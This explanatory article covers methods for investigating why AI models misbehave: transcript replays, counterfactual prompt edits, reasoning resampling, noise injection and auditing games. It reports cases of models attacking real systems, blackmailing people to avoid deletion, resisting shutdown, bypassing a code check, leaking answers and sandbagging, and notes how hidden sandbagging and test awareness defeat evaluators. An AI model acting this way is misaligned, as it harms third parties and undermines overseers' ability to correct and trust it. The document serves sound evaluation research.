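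Replays can also show that a model's good behaviour in a transcript was unlikely. In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It never stopped when the company name was made up, so the real name seems to have mattered, but it was rarely enough to make the model stop.

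The 5.5% figure is not enough to work out how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Changing the wording and the stakes

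The next step is to change details that should not matter, such as the customer's name or the order of the sentences. The evaluator could run ten rewordings of the complaint 40 times each. At a refusal rate of 5%, she should expect an average of two refusals per wording. Ten or more refusals for any one wording would happen by chance in fewer than one such test in 1,000, so that result would suggest a fixed response to something in the text. An even spread would suggest that the refusals don't depend on the wording, which could be true of either a deliberate policy or an accidental one.

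To separate those two, she has to change something that would affect the refusals if they had a purpose. If the agent refuses one claim in twenty at random to deter fraudsters, it should stop when there is nobody left to deter. She adds a sentence telling the agent that the shop closes for good tonight and that this is its last claim. In 400 new runs, the agent never refuses.

If the new sentence had no effect, the 20 refusals could have fallen anywhere among the 800 runs. The chance that all of them would fall in the first 400 is

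(400/800) × (399/799) × … × (381/781) ≈ 0.00000075

Including the opposite pattern, with all 20 in the second group, doubles the probability to 1.5 in a million. So the sentence almost certainly changed the agent's behaviour.

This still doesn't prove that the agent had been refusing on purpose. Telling it that the shop is closing might make it more generous, or lead it to skip the eligibility check, where it sometimes makes mistakes. Researchers call an altered prompt like this a counterfactual prompt. Aditya and Gerson, who used many of them to study models' motives, warn that it is often hard to tell what an edit really changed.

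The evaluator can narrow the possibilities with more edits. Adding a sentence about the shop moving its warehouse tonight would test whether any unusual news stops the refusals. She could also remove the purpose another way, by stating that the shop has already verified the customer and the claim, or strengthen it by reporting a wave of fraud. If the refusal rate rises and falls with the strength of the purpose across several differently worded edits, an accident becomes a much less plausible explanation. Smaller effects need more runs. To reliably detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%, she would need about 900 runs of each version.

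Anthropic used this approach to study an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was very similar to its fictional target's. The model might have gone ahead because it thought the company was fake, or because it thought it had permission. Researchers edited the transcript and sampled what the model did next.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model accessed the company's system |
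|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while further evidence that the company was real made almost none. In nearly all of the remaining 23%, the model only read data or public pages. This supports the second explanation and suggests that clear limits on the task would have prevented most of the harm.

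Claude Mythos 5 responded differently in another incident, in which it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while writing that its surroundings were a simulation. In replays, the researchers added evidence that the systems were real just before the model committed to this plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the next step stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. An evaluator who measured only what the model wrote would have concluded that the milder evidence worked.

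The position of an edit matters too. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in the text, but in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Unclear instructions can also make a model's behaviour vary. In one test, models working through mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to, which looked like self-preservation. The article *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the test and found that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped resisting.

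This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, since a model with such a drive would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification. It is weaker evidence against a mild drive, because a clearer order also gives a model more reason to obey. A useful control would be an equally unclear instruction unrelated to survival, such as one to allow a file to be locked before the work is finished. If models ignored that instruction just as often, the original result could be explained without self-preservation.

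Seemingly harmless instructions can also have large effects. The same article cites a study by Hopman and colleagues in which models blackmailed people who were about to delete them. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

For the refund agent, the evaluator would take the clause that could seem to exclude the claim and rewrite it to cover the claim plainly. If the refusals stop, the agent was probably misreading the rule in one run out of twenty.

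### Model forensics

Researchers first called this kind of investigation model incrimination, but now usually call it model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. The two need different safeguards, because an agent that means to delete files may find a way round a filter that would stop one doing so by mistake.

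The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the environment to test what each explanation predicts. Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so the paper requires several independent experiments to support the same explanation. It applies the protocol to six environments in which agents do something concerning.

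In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, had to add an automatic check for one kind of coding error to a software library and then save a small change. The library already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the change. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check without fixing all the errors. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be.

If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have left errors alone less often when there were fewer to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised another person in the same position to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi has a real tendency to avoid effort. The gradual fall is more convincing than a single comparison, because an accidental side effect of one edit is unlikely to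 produce it.

The researchers could not establish whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model with something to hide would choose the narrower review more often after cheating, but Kimi did not. It may not have known that the user would object, or it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the options, or been willing to cheat but not to hide it.

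The explanation for another Kimi case is less certain than the article suggests. Kimi had to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems, and it often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to record after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The article attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, but Kimi could also tell from the new requirement that someone was looking for this kind of cheating, which would have given it a good reason to stop if it had been cheating knowingly.

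Several motives can also combine to produce one behaviour. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the review with routine content.

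Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when several possible motives were removed together. Some edits had an effect only after the stronger influences were gone, so testing each motive separately would have missed them. Kimi's own explanations were a poor guide because it cited many motives at once and ethics was not the one it cited most often.

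Kimi's disclosure rate also depended on the recipient of the email. It disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson argue that a purely ethical motive would have produced more even rates, and that Kimi was also responding to the recipient's financial stake in the company.

### Knowing and acting

UK AISI tested more directly whether a model knew it was doing harm. In the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project while referring to that person as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

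After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (exact 95% interval 3% to 31%).

The model therefore had the relevant facts and could reach the right conclusion from them. But a direct question draws attention to the harm, and the model may not have considered it while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation between ignorance and intent, which they call motivated reasoning. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would allow the task to continue.

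A language model may not have a single belief that explains why it acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a network produces an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. The article therefore uses "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. If the aim of deterring fraud predicts how the refund agent behaves in new situations, the evaluator could call it the agent's motive for refusing claims, whether or not the agent has anything like a human intention.

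### Resampling the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the evaluator can look for the point at which the outcome changed. Suppose run 217 ended in a refusal. She continues the run 100 times from just before the sentence "The customer is not eligible", and 100 times from just after it. If 4 of the first 100 continuations end in refusal and 93 of the second 100 do, the outcome changed at that sentence.

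Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, turned this into a measure of how much each sentence matters. They delete a sentence, let the model write another in its place and finish its answer, and keep the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning. If p_k is the share of those runs with outcome k, and q_k is the share when the original sentence stays, the sentence's importance is

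Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the sentence makes no difference. For the refund agent, if 93% of runs end in refusal with the original sentence and 4% with a different one, the sentence's importance is 0.04 × log(0.04/0.93) + 0.96 × log(0.96/0.07), or about 2.4.

A model often repeats a deleted idea later in its reasoning, which hides the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore delete the idea each time it returns, and count the deletions needed before it stops reappearing. Their stricter measure of importance uses only the runs in which the idea never reappears.

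They applied both measures to the blackmail scenario, using four open reasoning models and 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after one to four deletions. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a change of two to four percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the victim with a threat, mattered more. The models' statements about survival therefore seem to have been mostly commentary on a decision that had other causes.

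This result depends partly on how the method tests whether two sentences differ in meaning. It computes an automatic similarity score and counts a replacement as different if its score is below the median, so about half of all replacements count as different even if most are close paraphrases. That would tend to make every kind of sentence look less important, but it would not easily explain why plans mattered more than statements about survival.

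Writing a replacement sentence by hand is simpler but can mislead. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the outcome hardly changed, and the models often ignored them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. But handwritten text can also have a large effect. When Anthropic started its research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the share of replays in which it stopped attacking rose from 5.5% to 100%. A neutral opening also raised the share to 14%, so an evaluator needs a neutral insertion for comparison.

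Resampling can also uncover an influence that is missing from the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model had followed the hint without mentioning it, then copied its reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, because the hint had slightly influenced many steps.

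An evaluator could use the same method to check whether a hidden date influences the refund agent. If the refusal rate jumps at one sentence that contains a slip, the refusal was probably an accident. If the rate rises gradually in all 20 refusals, something in the prompt may be making the agent more likely to refuse.

### Whether a look inside the model helps

Running hundreds of altered prompts is slow, and it would be quicker to read the cause of a behaviour from the model's internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether current tools can do this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* The paper, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, introduces CHIVE, which searches transcripts for unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. Each experiment edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case,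 CHIVE's explanation for a coding error by the model Gemma was that the parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

The researchers then gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also make five queries to one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions across two target models and three families of predictors.

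The tools usually identified both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to recognise in a model's internal activity. Until someone shows this, readings of that activity are weak evidence about why a model acted. Anthropic was similarly cautious about its own readings of Mythos 5. In 19% of the actions for which the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, a tool detected signs that it was real.

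CHIVE's sample size suits common behaviours better than rare ones. A behaviour that appears in 5% of responses would be absent from a sample of 30 about 21% of the time, so an edit that seemed to remove it might have done nothing. The refund evaluator needs hundreds of runs for each edit, so predicting which edits are worth trying is more valuable. Karvonen and colleagues made some progress on such predictions by training two Qwen models on CHIVE's results. Both models became better at predicting their own responses to edits, including in a setting the training had not covered, which used planted hints.

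### Finding ability that a model hides

Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test, is a special case because the evaluator is looking for something the model does not do. If a model sandbags only some of the time, repeated runs can expose the ability it hides. A model that solves a hard problem in 1 run out of 20, with an answer it could not have guessed, has at least some of the ability that the other 19 runs failed to show. Those 19 failures may or may not have been deliberate, and the one success does not settle which. Detecting sandbagging in a model that fails every time requires a different method.

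Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding small random numbers to the model's weights. This kind of damage should lower an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever holds the score down before it destroys the ability itself, so the score rises. They increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this five times, and calculated

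improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | The prompt told it to answer wrongly | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | The prompt told it to answer wrongly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Training hid its ability behind a password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
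| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A note warned that a high score would prevent its deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The largest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is not the strongest evidence. A score cannot exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% without noise. Guessing at random among four options would score 25%, so noise that merely made the model guess would have more than doubled its score without restoring any ability. The mathematics results avoid this problem because those questions have no options to choose from.

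Even a real recovery in score does not show that the model was trying to deceive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar test in which DeepSeek-R1 often took the warning about deployment as an instruction to score badly. Noise could also restore the score of a model that was trying to obey such an instruction.

UK AISI later tested how well evaluators could find sandbagging when someone was trying to hide it (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some models distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team then had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one sandbagger. After another 80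 hours, in which training was allowed, it got two right, one fewer than if it had called all five honest.

Reading transcripts failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best, and restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a rise did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training before measuring a model's ability, to remove any sandbagging even if nobody can detect it. They caution that a model that developed its own reasons to sandbag could be harder to correct than one that learned to respond to a password.

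The second team did not use noise during the game. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. It showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

These experiments show what evaluators could miss, but give little evidence of how often models sandbag without being prompted. UK AISI had found models that could sandbag when prompted but had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the law firm CMS.

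### When the model suspects a test

Another drawback of the sentence about the shop's last claim is that it sounds contrived. If the agent suspects a test and behaves well for that reason, the refusals will stop whether or not they served a purpose. Evaluation awareness can therefore produce the same result as a deliberate policy, with 20 refusals against none.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish it from simulation awareness, in which a model recognises that its surroundings are artificial but not what the test is meant to measure. They consider this less serious because such a model doesn't know which behaviour would pass. In the whistleblowing experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test. That is reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

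Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a test was meant to detect a particular harmful action and took it for that reason. An evaluator who finds evaluation awareness therefore cannot assume that the true rate of harm is higher than the measured rate.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates comparisons between them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising the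 test. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

Most of these investigations also depend on reading the model's reasoning. Evaluators can count refusals under different prompts without it, but they usually need it to decide which prompts to try. Without it, they might never think to test whether Kimi disliked the work or Opus 4.7 thought it had permission. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If visible reasoning becomes less informative, evaluators will have to guess at more explanations and test each one with more runs.

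Evidence from ordinary use avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 scheming-related incidents, found by searching more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. But a transcript shared as a screenshot seldom includes the full prompt, the settings or the state of the tools, so an evaluator usually cannot replay the incident with one detail changed.
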